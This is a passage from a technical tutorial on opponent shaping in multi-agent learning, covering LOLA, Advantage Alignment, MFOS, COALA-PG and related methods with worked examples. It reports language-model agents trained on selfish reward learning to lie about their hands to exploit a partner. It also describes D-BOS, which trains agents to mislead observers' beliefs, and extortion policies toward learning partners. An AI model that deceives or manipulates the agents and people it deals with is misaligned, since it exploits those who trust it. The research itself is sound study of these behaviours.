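B_t = B_{t−1} + VI_i→k − VI_k→i

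Its intrinsic reward is the previous balance multiplied by its own influence on i:

r_t = B_{t−1} · VI_k→i

A positive balance therefore rewards k for helping i, and a negative balance rewards it for harming i.

Suppose A is a Reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents usually cooperate half the time, and value influence counts only the current round. A cooperates and B defects. A receives 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so B's influence on A is −1.5. B receives 5 instead of an average of 3, so A's influence on B is +2. The balance, which is B's influence on A minus A's influence on B, falls from 0 to −3.5. In the next round B cooperates. If A defects, its influence on B is −1.5, which earns it an intrinsic reward of −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. Cooperating would earn it −5.25. If A defects, B's influence on A is +2, so the balance returns to −3.5 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.

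Two Reciprocators are also unlikely to keep retaliating against each other. If they estimate value influence in the same way, their balances are equal and opposite. When A's balance is −3.5, B's is +3.5, and that positive balance rewards B for making amends.

Over time, B learns that A treats it better after B cooperates. Suppose B's cooperation raises A's probability of cooperating in the next round from 0.2 to 0.9. If B cooperates half the time in that round, the increase is worth 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.45 points to B. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is 2.2 points, more than the 1 or 2 points B gives up by cooperating. B's estimate of the value of cooperating therefore rises, and A needs no information about how B computes it. This only works if B gives enough weight to later rewards.

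Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, using exact expected returns. They also tested three other methods of shaping an opponent, two of which appear in the table below. LOLA, by Foerster and colleagues, accounts for the opponent's next update, and Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS) learns over many updates how an opponent responds.

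| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.96 |
| Reciprocator | Naive | −1.03 | −1.06 | −2.09 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 | −2.82 |
| MFOS | Naive | −0.65 | −1.88 | −2.53 |
| MFOS | Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 | −2.04 |

The Reciprocator brought a naive learner close to full cooperation and shared the gains almost equally. MFOS earned more, but its naive opponent did little better than under mutual defection. MFOS had only a small advantage against a Reciprocator.

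Cooperation was less stable when agents learned from sampled games. Once a naive learner cooperates predictably, its cooperation no longer differs from what the Reciprocator expects, and its value influence falls towards zero. The Reciprocator then follows the environment's reward and starts to defect. This shifts the balance until the intrinsic reward favours cooperation again, and the cycle repeats. To slow such changes in expectations, Zhou and colleagues update the estimates only periodically and from several past episodes. This also makes it harder for an opponent to lower the standard by which a Reciprocator judges it.

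In the Coin Game, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, averaged over eight runs. Foerster and colleagues reported about 2 for LOLA agents that had to model their opponents. But both Reciprocators received the added reward, which arguably turns the dilemma into a more cooperative game. A better test of shaping is the match between a Reciprocator and a naive learner, in which the naive learner learned to take a larger share of coins of its own colour than it did against MFOS. Against the Reciprocator, it collected about as many coins as before, whereas MFOS mostly prevented it from reaching them.

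A Reciprocator needs to see the full state and everyone's actions and rewards, but often it won't know others' rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines agents that see what happens to others but not the rewards they receive, and that infer those rewards from their own. The inferred rewards work as well as the true ones in some settings but not in others. An agent that judges others by its own rewards could easily mistake a favour for a harm if the others value different things.

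## Anticipating another agent's next learning step

In Learning to Incentivize Others, an agent calculates how giving another agent a reward will change that agent's next update. It could make the same calculation for its ordinary actions, without giving any reward. Foerster and colleagues had already proposed this in Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the first method of *opponent shaping*, which means choosing actions or updates for their effect on what another agent learns. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including a partner, and an agent that uses opponent shaping is a *shaper*.

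### LOLA's extra term

A naive learner changes its policy in the direction that raises V¹(θ¹, θ²), its return if agent 2 keeps its present policy. A LOLA agent tries to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after agent 2 has taken one more learning step. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, so this step is

Δθ² = η · ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to agent 2's parameters, θ², and η is the *look-ahead step*, the learning rate that LOLA assumes for agent 2. If the step is small, then

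V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ · ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

To find its update, agent 1 differentiates the right-hand side with respect to its own parameters, θ¹. These affect the last term in two ways: they change the step agent 2 will take, and they change how much agent 1 gains from a given step. Foerster and colleagues keep the effect on agent 2's step and drop the other, because they want to study how one agent directs another's learning. The update is

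θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹ + δη · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V²

Without the last term, this is the naive learner's update with step size δ. The last term contains

- ∇₂V¹, which is how agent 1's return changes with agent 2's parameters, and so the direction in which agent 1 would benefit from agent 2 moving;
- ∇₁∇₂V², the cross-derivative of agent 2's return, which is how much a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 will move;
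- η, which is how far agent 2 will move.

LOLA's extra term doesn't always favour cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, suppose A and B ignore the past and cooperate with probabilities p and q. A's payoff rises by 4 − p per unit of q. The slope of B's payoff in q is −(1 + p), so the cross-derivative is −1. The extra term is therefore −η(4 − p), which pushes A towards defection faster than a naive learner would move. The sign can change if the agents remember the last round. If A becomes more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, B has more to gain from cooperating, and the extra term then favours reciprocity.

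### A two-variable example

Suppose agent 1 controls a number x, agent 2 controls a number y, and their payoffs are

V¹ = 2y − x²/2

V² = xy − y²/2

Agent 1's value increases with y but includes a penalty of x²/2. The slope of V² in y is x − y, so agent 2 moves y towards x.

If both are naive learners, agent 1 sees only the cost of x. The slope of its payoff in x is −x, so x falls to 0, y follows, and both payoffs are 0. A LOLA agent adds η times the slope of V¹ in y, which is 2, times the cross-derivative of V², which is 1. The total slope is −x + 2η. With a look-ahead step of 0.5, x settles at 1 and so does y. (The effect that LOLA drops is zero here.)

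Agent 1 could do even better by choosing a value of x and holding it until agent 2 has fully adapted. Since y would end up equal to x, agent 1's payoff would be 2x − x²/2, which is highest at x = 2.

| Agent 1 | x and y | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, look-ahead step 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| LOLA, look-ahead step 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
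| LOLA, look-ahead step 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Full commitment | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Anticipating one step raises both payoffs, although agent 1 maximizes only its own. But LOLA stops raising x too soon. If agent 1 raises x by 1, agent 2 will eventually raise y by 1, which adds 2 points to agent 1's payoff. With a look-ahead step of 0.5, LOLA counts only the first rise of 0.5, which adds 1 point. Under full commitment, agent 1 gets a payoff of 2. This is its Stackelberg value, the highest payoff it can get by committing to a strategy first, when agent 2 then plays its best response.

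A longer look-ahead step is not a reliable remedy. At a step of 1, LOLA happens to predict agent 2's full response. At a step of 2, it predicts twice that response, and agent 1 sets x so high that its payoff falls back to 0. Methods that shape another agent over many updates try to learn the full response instead.

### LOLA in repeated games

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the same Prisoner's Dilemma as their naive learners, which had averaged −1.98 a step, almost the −2 of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients averaged −1.06 over 50 runs, close to the −1 of constant cooperation. Most learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Pairs that estimated gradients from sampled games averaged −1.17, with more variation between runs.

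In a separate set of matches, they compared pairs of different learners:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its partner uses. Second-order LOLA assumes that the other agent also uses LOLA. This assumption is more accurate, but it lowered both agents' rewards. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that agents have no incentive to keep adding levels of anticipation. They also noted that they had tested only gradient-based learners, and that an adversary searching more widely might find a way to exploit LOLA.

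LOLA also helped in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Naive learners settled on predictable patterns that the other player could exploit, so their rewards varied widely. LOLA agents learned to play heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium.

In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% of the time when they had to estimate the parameters from each other's actions. An agent can't recover the exact parameters this way, since many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour.

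### Faults and repairs

LOLA requires the other agent's learning rule, its rewards and, ideally, its parameters. It also requires the cross-derivative, which is noisy and takes a lot of computation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) describe LOLA's computational demands as quadratic in the number of parameters. They trained only about 0.1% as many parameters as the language model contains. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 7 million, but a full table of cross-derivatives between two such agents would still have 49 trillion entries.

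Another fault appears when both agents use LOLA. Each assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is then false. Suppose two agents take amounts x and y from a shared resource, and their payoffs are

V¹ = x − (x + y)²/2

V² = y − (x + y)²/2

Naive learners that start out equal each take 0.5 and receive a payoff of 0. LOLA predicts that if agent 1 takes more, agent 2 will respond by taking less. When both agents use LOLA, they both take more and neither gives way. At a look-ahead step of 0.5, each ends up taking 1 and receiving −1, so both would have done better as naive learners. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) call this behaviour "arrogant" in *COLA*.

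Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) addresses a problem with LOLA, which can pull agents away from a *stable fixed point*, a pair of policies at which naive learners would settle. *LOQA* (2024) describes SOS as a mixture of LOLA and an older method, LookAhead, which also predicts agent 2's next step but without trying to change it. In the shared-resource example, LookAhead agents still take 0.5 each. In the earlier example, however, LookAhead leaves x at 0 because its extra term is zero there. SOS agents are guaranteed to converge to stable fixed points, but Willi and colleagues point out that they still make inconsistent assumptions about each other.

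One way to remove the inconsistency is to add more levels, so that each agent assumes the other is a LOLA agent, then a second-order LOLA agent, and so on. If this converges, the two updates are consistent, meaning each is the right response to the other. But it may not converge. Willi and colleagues measured how far the updates were from consistency in a simple test game. With a look-ahead step of 1, the error was 128 for LOLA, 512 at the third level and 131,072 at the sixth. With a step of 0.1, the error shrank at each of these levels.

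Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), trains two neural networks to output the agents' updates and adjusts the networks until the updates are consistent. In that game, the error was close to zero at every step size tested. COLA also converged over a wider range of look-ahead steps than LOLA. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it achieved a nearly optimal total payoff but did not find tit-for-tat.

Researchers had suspected that LOLA moves agents away from stable fixed points because its updates are inconsistent. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can do this too. In the shared-resource example, a consistent pair of updates with a step of 0.5 leads each agent to take about 0.68 and receive −0.25, which is better than the −1 from LOLA but worse than the 0 that naive learners receive. COLA also requires full knowledge of both agents' payoffs and parameters.

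LOLA's prediction of another agent's learning step depends on how that agent's policy is parameterized. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with a probability given by the sigmoid of a parameter θ. If the sigmoid is applied to 2θ instead, agent 2 can play exactly the same policies, but each gradient step changes its probability of cooperating by about four times as much. LOLA would therefore shape the same behaviour differently. Proximal LOLA (POLA), introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), avoids this by measuring the size of a step by how much the policy changes.

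All three methods still differentiate through an imagined update of the other agent, so they do not remove the cost of doing so.

### Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* assumes that agent 2 is more likely to choose actions from which it expects a higher return, instead of assuming that agent 2 takes gradient steps. Agent 1 can then influence agent 2's choices by changing what those actions lead to. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reduces this idea to a small change in an ordinary policy gradient.

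Their method assumes that agent 2's probability of choosing an action b is proportional to exp(β · Q²(b)), where Q²(b) is agent 2's expected return from b. If b turned out well for agent 1, agent 1 benefits from a rise in Q²(b), because agent 2 will then choose b more often. Agent 1 can raise Q²(b) by doing things that benefit agent 2 after it has chosen b. If b turned out badly for agent 1, it should do things that harm agent 2. Agent 1 therefore replaces its advantage at step t with

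A*_t = A¹_t + βγ · H_t · A²_t

H_t = Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) · A¹_k

A¹_t and A²_t are the two agents' advantages at step t, given both their actions. H_t is the discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages. In practice, the designer sets the weight β.

If H_t is positive, agent 1 has done better than expected so far, and the extra term favours actions that benefit agent 2. If H_t is negative, the term favours actions that harm agent 2.

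Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 and have so far cooperated at random half the time. Each expects 2.25 points a round. If A cooperates now, it loses 0.75 points on average compared with that expectation, and B gains 1.75. Let β be 1 and γ be 0.9, and let there have been one earlier round:

| Earlier round | A's advantage then | Extra term for cooperating now | Modified advantage of cooperating now |
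| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| A defected, B cooperated | +2.75 | +3.90 | +3.15 |
| A cooperated, B defected | −2.25 | −3.19 | −3.94 |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −1.77 | −2.52 |

An ordinary policy gradient would use −0.75 in every row and make A less likely to cooperate. The modified advantage makes A more likely to cooperate after B cooperates and less likely after B defects, so A moves towards tit-for-tat.

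Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives, because it treats A²_t as a constant when differentiating. The training program estimates A²_t from agent 2's rewards, just as it estimates A¹_t from agent 1's. It differentiates only the log-probability of agent 1's own action, as in any policy gradient, so the method also works with PPO. Agent 1 no longer needs agent 2's parameters or learning rate, but it must know or estimate agent 2's rewards.

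Duque and colleagues also present a proof that LOLA is a form of Advantage Alignment. However, the proof uses the effect that LOLA drops and leaves out the effect it keeps. The resulting update is LookAhead's, which Willi and colleagues say involves no shaping, so the proof doesn't establish the result for LOLA. LOLA and Advantage Alignment may still be closely related, since LOLA's extra term also multiplies a quantity based on one agent's return by one based on the other's.

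They also show that the extra term does not move agents away from a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone. Such equilibria include constant mutual defection, where both agents' advantages are zero and so is the extra term. The method therefore depends on the agents exploring enough to discover cooperation before they settle into defection.

### The Coin Game and Commons Harvest

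Duque and colleagues first confirmed that the method learns a policy close to tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They then held a league in the Coin Game, in which an agent lost 3 points whenever another agent took a coin of its colour. The league included agents trained with Advantage Alignment, LOQA, POLA and Model-Free Opponent Shaping, and agents programmed to always cooperate, always defect or act at random. For each pairing of learning methods, ten trained agents of one kind played ten of the other.

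Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with the agent that always cooperated, and the agent that always defected couldn't exploit them. They did about as well as LOQA agents, so the method's advantages over LOQA are that it is simpler and easier to use when agents choose from a continuous range of actions.

To test such a case, Duque and colleagues used a negotiation game in which two agents simultaneously claim between 0 and 5 units of each item. If an item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other, and both claim 5 units, they split it and receive 2.5 and 0.5. If only the agent that values it more claims it, that agent receives 5. PPO agents claimed the maximum of every item. PPO agents trained on the sum of rewards shared well with each other but let selfish agents exploit them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation. However,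 training was unstable, and the results come from the point in training when the agents had earned the most.

The most demanding test was Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, six patches of apples and image inputs. In the evaluation, five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two agents that harvested greedily. The score is the average return of the five copies, scaled so that random agents score 0. Advantage Alignment scored 1.63, and the next-best method scored 0.94.

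That score belongs to the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how well a typical run does. It also leaves out the two greedy agents, so it is not the collective return of all seven. The effect of β makes the difference clear:

| β | What most runs learned |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | To eat apples as fast as possible |
| 1 | To guard a patch, drive others away and harvest it with some restraint |
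| 2 | To move between patches and leave some apples in each |

Agents with β = 2 had the highest collective return when they played only with each other, but greedy agents exploited them, so β = 2 was not the best setting in mixed groups. The score of 1.63 comes from agents with β = 1, which protect their apples by force.

With more than two agents, the method also becomes less precise about whom to reward. The modified advantage is then

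A*_t = A¹_t + βγ · H_t · Σ_{j≠1} A^j_t

where the sum covers all the other agents. H_t records how well things have gone for agent 1 but not who was responsible. If one of six others exploits agent 1, H_t falls, and the extra term then favours harming all six. The Reciprocators of Zhou and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate balance for each agent.

The method can still raise the collective return in a group. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied it to a 100-year simulation in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. In the default setup, five companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change, and three investors choose which companies to fund. Advantage Alignment agents ended with greater total wealth than PPO agents, including PPO agents with added rewards for climate-friendly investment. They also spent less on climate measures than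 those agents. But private and collective interests hardly conflicted under the simulation's original settings, so the researchers made climate spending up to 70 times as effective to create a social dilemma. The gain is therefore evidence about the learning method, but only weak evidence about real investment policy.

### Tests on language models

Language models begin with habits learned from human text, which might make them more cooperative than randomly initialised networks. Piche and colleagues trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own reward. One test was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the game's name hidden and the moves called A and B. All the models cooperated some of the time at first, then drifted towards constant defection. Training on individual reward also led to greedy behaviour in two bargaining games.

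In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message before they claim coins. Together they earn 100 points if the winner takes all the coins, but 55 if both claim all ten and get five each. Agents trained on individual reward described their hands honestly but then claimed all ten coins.

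Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to these models. They estimated each advantage by comparing a game's return with the average of other games that had the same random events. The agents played against themselves and, in half the games, against earlier versions of themselves. Across eight training runs, the results were:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, cooperating with cooperators and losing only the first round to constant defectors.
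- In a bargaining game without messages, they earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. A single defection could make them defect from then on.
- In Trust-and-Split, six of the eight runs reached a high joint payoff. The agents claimed almost everything with a winning hand and almost nothing with a losing one, but nearly always defected against greedy partners.

The researchers then froze an agent and trained a new one against it on individual reward alone. Against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, the new agent learned to take most of the points, sometimes by lying about which hand wins. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. The frozen agent doesn't learn or anticipate the new agent's learning, so it influences that learning only through reciprocity. Advantage Alignment is a way to find a reciprocal policy, which keeps its influence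 after training ends.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. There was only one run against GPT-5 nano, and the six frozen agents came from the six successful runs in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned by a standard method, and a shaper might exploit tit-for-tat better. All the tests involved just two agents playing ten rounds.

### Shaping what others believe

In games with hidden roles, an agent's influence depends on who the others think it is. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, train an agent to account for how its actions will change these beliefs. Their method, D-BOS, assumes that an observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

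b′(z) = π(a | o, z) · b(z) / Σ_z′ π(a | o, z′) · b(z′)

Here b(z) is the observer's probability that the agent has role z, and π(a | o, z) is the probability that an agent with this role would take action a given its observation o.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is a spy. The agent then takes an action that spies choose 60% of the time and others 20% of the time. The observer's estimate rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If spies chose the action 30% of the time, the estimate would rise only to 60%. A spy can therefore stay better hidden by acting less like a typical spy, and an agent that wants allies to recognise it can act more like its own type.

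D-BOS applies the formula over k steps and uses a second network to estimate the agent's expected return given the observers' final beliefs. It then changes the agent's policy to produce beliefs that raise this estimate. Sane and colleagues show that LOLA has the same structure, with agent 2's parameters in place of an observer's beliefs and a gradient step in place of Bayes' rule. But an observer's beliefs can change while its parameters stay fixed, so in this respect D-BOS influences observers' behaviour more directly than their learning.

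They compared D-BOS with plain PPO and with an earlier method that rewards an agent for deception at every step. These are the shaping agent's results, with standard errors in brackets:

| Game | PPO | Rewarded deception | Best D-BOS version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avalon, win rate | 0.343 (0.032) | 0.243 (0.098) | 0.557 (0.048) |
| Rescue-the-General, win rate | 0.101 (0.042) | 0.047 (0.011) | 0.205 (0.138) |
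| Coin Game with hidden roles, return | −4.960 (0.147) | −5.307 (0.285) | −4.227 (0.848) |

The gain over PPO is clearly larger than the errors only in Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage the other three. The best version there modelled each observer's point of view separately, which helps an agent that needs to mislead some players and inform others. In Rescue-the-General, looking further ahead lowered the win rate from 0.205 with k = 3 to 0.066 with k = 5, as errors in the predicted beliefs can build up from step to step.

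Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA or Advantage Alignment, which they considered too computationally demanding for these games. That reason is weaker for Advantage Alignment, which needs no second derivatives and had already worked with image inputs in Commons Harvest. The observers also trained alongside the shaping agent, so it is unknown whether D-BOS would be as good at misleading or informing unfamiliar players. When a spy wins more often, the players it deceives lose more often, so these results are no reason to expect a higher collective return.

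## Learning to shape another agent over many updates

A shaper can learn by trial and error how its behaviour affects another agent's policy over many updates, whereas LOLA calculates the other agent's next update. The shaper treats the other agent's learning as part of its environment, so it doesn't need a formula for the updates or second derivatives, but it does need far more training data.

### One trial

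Training consists of *trials*. A trial contains several episodes, and the other agent updates its policy between them. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, run each trial as follows:

1. The training program draws a partner with a new initial policy and clears the shaper's memory.
2. The two agents play an episode. The shaper's network weights stay fixed, but its memory changes at every step.
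3. The partner updates its policy using that episode, usually as a naive learner.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining episodes, and the shaper keeps its memory throughout.
5. The program adds up the shaper's rewards from all the episodes and adjusts the shaper's weights to increase the total.

With N episodes, the shaper maximises the average over trials of

J = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N,  where θ_{e+1} = U(θ_e, τ_e)

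Here R_e is the shaper's return in episode e, θ_e is the partner's policy parameters, τ_e is the record of the episode, and U is the partner's learning rule. The shaper's actions are part of τ_e, so they affect every later policy of the partner. The program has to run U but not differentiate it.

Take the two-variable example used for LOLA, in which agent 1 receives 2y − x²/2 and agent 2 moves y towards x. Suppose a trial has five episodes, y starts at 0, and agent 2 moves y halfway to x after each episode. Agent 1 then does best with these values:

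| Episode | x | y | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.88 | 0 | −1.76 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 2.34 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.21 | 2.42 | −0.73 |

Agent 1 accepts a loss at first to raise y. It then lowers x, because fewer episodes remain in which a higher y would benefit it, and in the last episode it exploits agent 2 outright. It earns 4.91 in total. Holding x at 1, as LOLA does with a look-ahead step of 0.5, would earn 3.63. Holding x at 2, the best long-run commitment, would earn only 2.25, because five episodes are too few to recover the early losses.

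### Memory within and across episodes

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory: *history*, which covers the current episode, and *context*, which covers the whole trial so far. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, history lets a shaper punish a defection in the previous round. Context lets it detect that its partner is cooperating more with each episode or has stopped learning.

In a test of whether context helps, the partner stopped learning after two episodes of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A shaper should then stop encouraging cooperation and exploit the partner's final policy. The shaper averaged a reward of −0.8 per step with context and −1.25 without it.

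A shaper doesn't always need to remember earlier episodes. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, a shaper whose memory was erased between episodes scored 0 instead of 0.5. With 100-round episodes, erasing the memory made no difference, because the shaper had time to infer the partner's current policy within each episode.

### MFOS and Shaper

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced MFOS, which uses two levels of policy. The inner policy plays the game, and the outer policy chooses or adjusts the inner policy for the next episode. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), the outer policy's input can be either all the agents' policy parameters or records of past play. In matrix games, Lu and colleagues gave MFOS the parameters, which specify its partner's exact policy but not the partner's learning rule. In the Coin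 Game, they gave it only records of past play.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, MFOS averaged −0.51 over trials of 100 updates against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. Against LOLA, MFOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA averaged −2.09. Both opponents could have done better by always defecting, which never earns less than −2.

In one plotted trial, MFOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. An *extortion* policy makes cooperation worthwhile for a partner but keeps most of the gain. The learner's policy swung back and forth because its gradient steps did not reach a best response before MFOS changed policy. Slow learning only partly explains why MFOS did well, since it still averaged −0.71 against a partner that could see its next policy and play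 a best response to it.

Lu and colleagues trained MFOS with both PPO and a genetic algorithm and reported the better result for each match. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm produced the exploitation described above, while PPO led to near-cooperation, with scores of −1.03 for MFOS and −1.02 for LOLA.

In the game of Chicken, a player gains by driving straight while the other swerves, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. LOLA scored 0.87 against MFOS's −0.94, because LOLA drove straight after its first update and MFOS had to start from a random policy. When MFOS could also learn its starting policy, it won 0.5 to −1.5.

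Lu and colleagues first trained MFOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other MFOS agents. Two MFOS agents trained this way cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging −1.01 each. In the Coin Game, the collective return was 41.1 for two MFOS agents, 19.6 for MFOS with a PPO learner and 8.5 for two PPO learners. Replacing one PPO learner with MFOS more than doubled the collective return, but the remaining PPO learner's own return fell from 4.25 to −24.62.

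Khan and colleagues replaced the two levels with a single recurrent network that keeps its internal state until the trial ends. They called this method Shaper and trained the network with evolution strategies, which try random changes to its weights and favour those that increase the total return of a trial. They compared Shaper with Good Shepherd, an earlier method with no memory of its own, among other methods.

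The table gives scores with a naive partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a grid version of it. In the grid version, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins before they interact, and the mix they hold sets their probability of cooperating.

| First agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent's reward per step | Sum | Grid version, each agent's reward per episode | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
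| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | −2.9 | 22.4, 21.5 | 43.9 |
| MFOS | −0.6, −2.3 | −2.9 | 15.5, 23.9 | 39.4 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | −2.3 | 16.2, 24.4 | 40.5 |
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | −4.0 | 5.6, 5.6 | 11.1 |

All three methods raised the collective return, but in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma the strongest shaper mainly benefited itself. Good Shepherd produced the highest collective return in that game and the most equal split.

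In the grid version, Shaper quickly picked up most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This left its partner with "cooperate" coins, and the partner earned some reward from them and learned to collect more. Shaper thus influenced its partner's learning through the shared state, by removing the opportunity to learn to defect.

Khan and colleagues also found two flaws in the Coin Game as a test of shaping. A trained shaper could take every coin before a new partner reached any, which stopped the partner from learning. The positions of agents and coins also often revealed earlier moves, so Good Shepherd did not need memory and scored 5.44, compared with 4.63 for Shaper. High scores in this game are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to guide another's learning. MFOS did have some effect on its partner's learning, since Lu and colleagues found that the PPO learner came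 to pick up more coins of its own colour.

### Learning-aware policy gradients

In the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Khan and colleagues found that MFOS earned 7.4 when trained with PPO and 15.5 when trained with evolution strategies. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) suggest a likely reason in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. A naive learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and averages over them before it updates. An action in one game therefore affects the partner's later behaviour in all of them, and an ordinary policy gradient misses most of that effect.

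Their method, COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients), corrects this. With B parallel games, its gradient is the average over trials of

∇J = Σ_b Σ_l ∇ log π(a_l^b | h_l^b) · (1/B) · ( G_l^b + Σ_b′ F_l^b′ )

where a_l^b is the shaper's action at step l of game b, and h_l^b is everything it has observed in that game since the trial began. G_l^b is its remaining reward in the current episode of that game. F_l^b′ is its reward from all later episodes of game b′, and the last sum covers the whole batch.

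Suppose there are ten parallel games and cooperating in one of them loses the shaper 1 point now. The partner's next update then makes the partner slightly more cooperative, which earns the shaper 0.3 points in each game over the rest of the trial. An estimate based only on the game in which the shaper cooperated gives −1 + 0.3 = −0.7, so the shaper would learn to defect. COALA-PG gives (−1 + 10 × 0.3)/10 = +0.2, which is the true effect on the shaper's average return.

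Meulemans and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. It requires no access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. They add that the MFOS update gives too much weight to the current episode, which has a similar effect to ignoring the other games.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG first got naive learners to defect less, then exploited them towards the end of the trial, as in the five-episode example. Agents trained with the MFOS update, or with a gradient that left out the other games, defected from the start and earned less. Lu and colleagues had obtained better results with MFOS in this game, but they calculated returns exactly instead of estimating them from sampled play.

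### When shapers cooperate

Whether shapers exploit, defect or cooperate depends on their training partners. Meulemans and colleagues compared several arrangements in the Prisoner's Dilemma, using exact returns:

| Training partners | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Naive learners only | The shaper extorts them, even if it starts out always defecting |
| Other shapers only | Mutual defection |
| Naive learners first, then another shaper | Extortion at first, then cooperation |
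| Naive learners and shapers together | Shapers cooperate with each other |

To see how extortion can turn into cooperation, suppose that A cooperates 60% of the time after B has cooperated and never after B has defected. Each agent earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. B then averages 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points a round if it always cooperates and 1 if it always defects. When B always cooperates, A averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 points, so B does better by cooperating even though A gets an unfair share.

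Suppose B adopts the same policy as A. Both agents soon stop cooperating and earn 1 point a round. But each could earn 1.8 by always cooperating while the other kept its current policy, so each agent's attempt to extort the other gives the other a reason to cooperate more.

Shapers that train only with each other don't reach this point. During a trial between two shapers, neither updates its weights, so neither can observe how its behaviour affects the other's learning. If both start by defecting, neither learns that rewarding cooperation would make the other more cooperative. Shapers get that experience by training with naive learners. In the mixed group, mutual defection is not an equilibrium, because a shaper can gain by learning to shape its naive partners.

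Meulemans and colleagues offer a similar explanation for LOLA's success. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and earned little.

With sampled games, COALA-PG agents again cooperated with each other only if the training group included naive learners. The agents had to infer from play which kind of partner they faced. Agents trained with the MFOS update failed to cooperate even in the mixed group.

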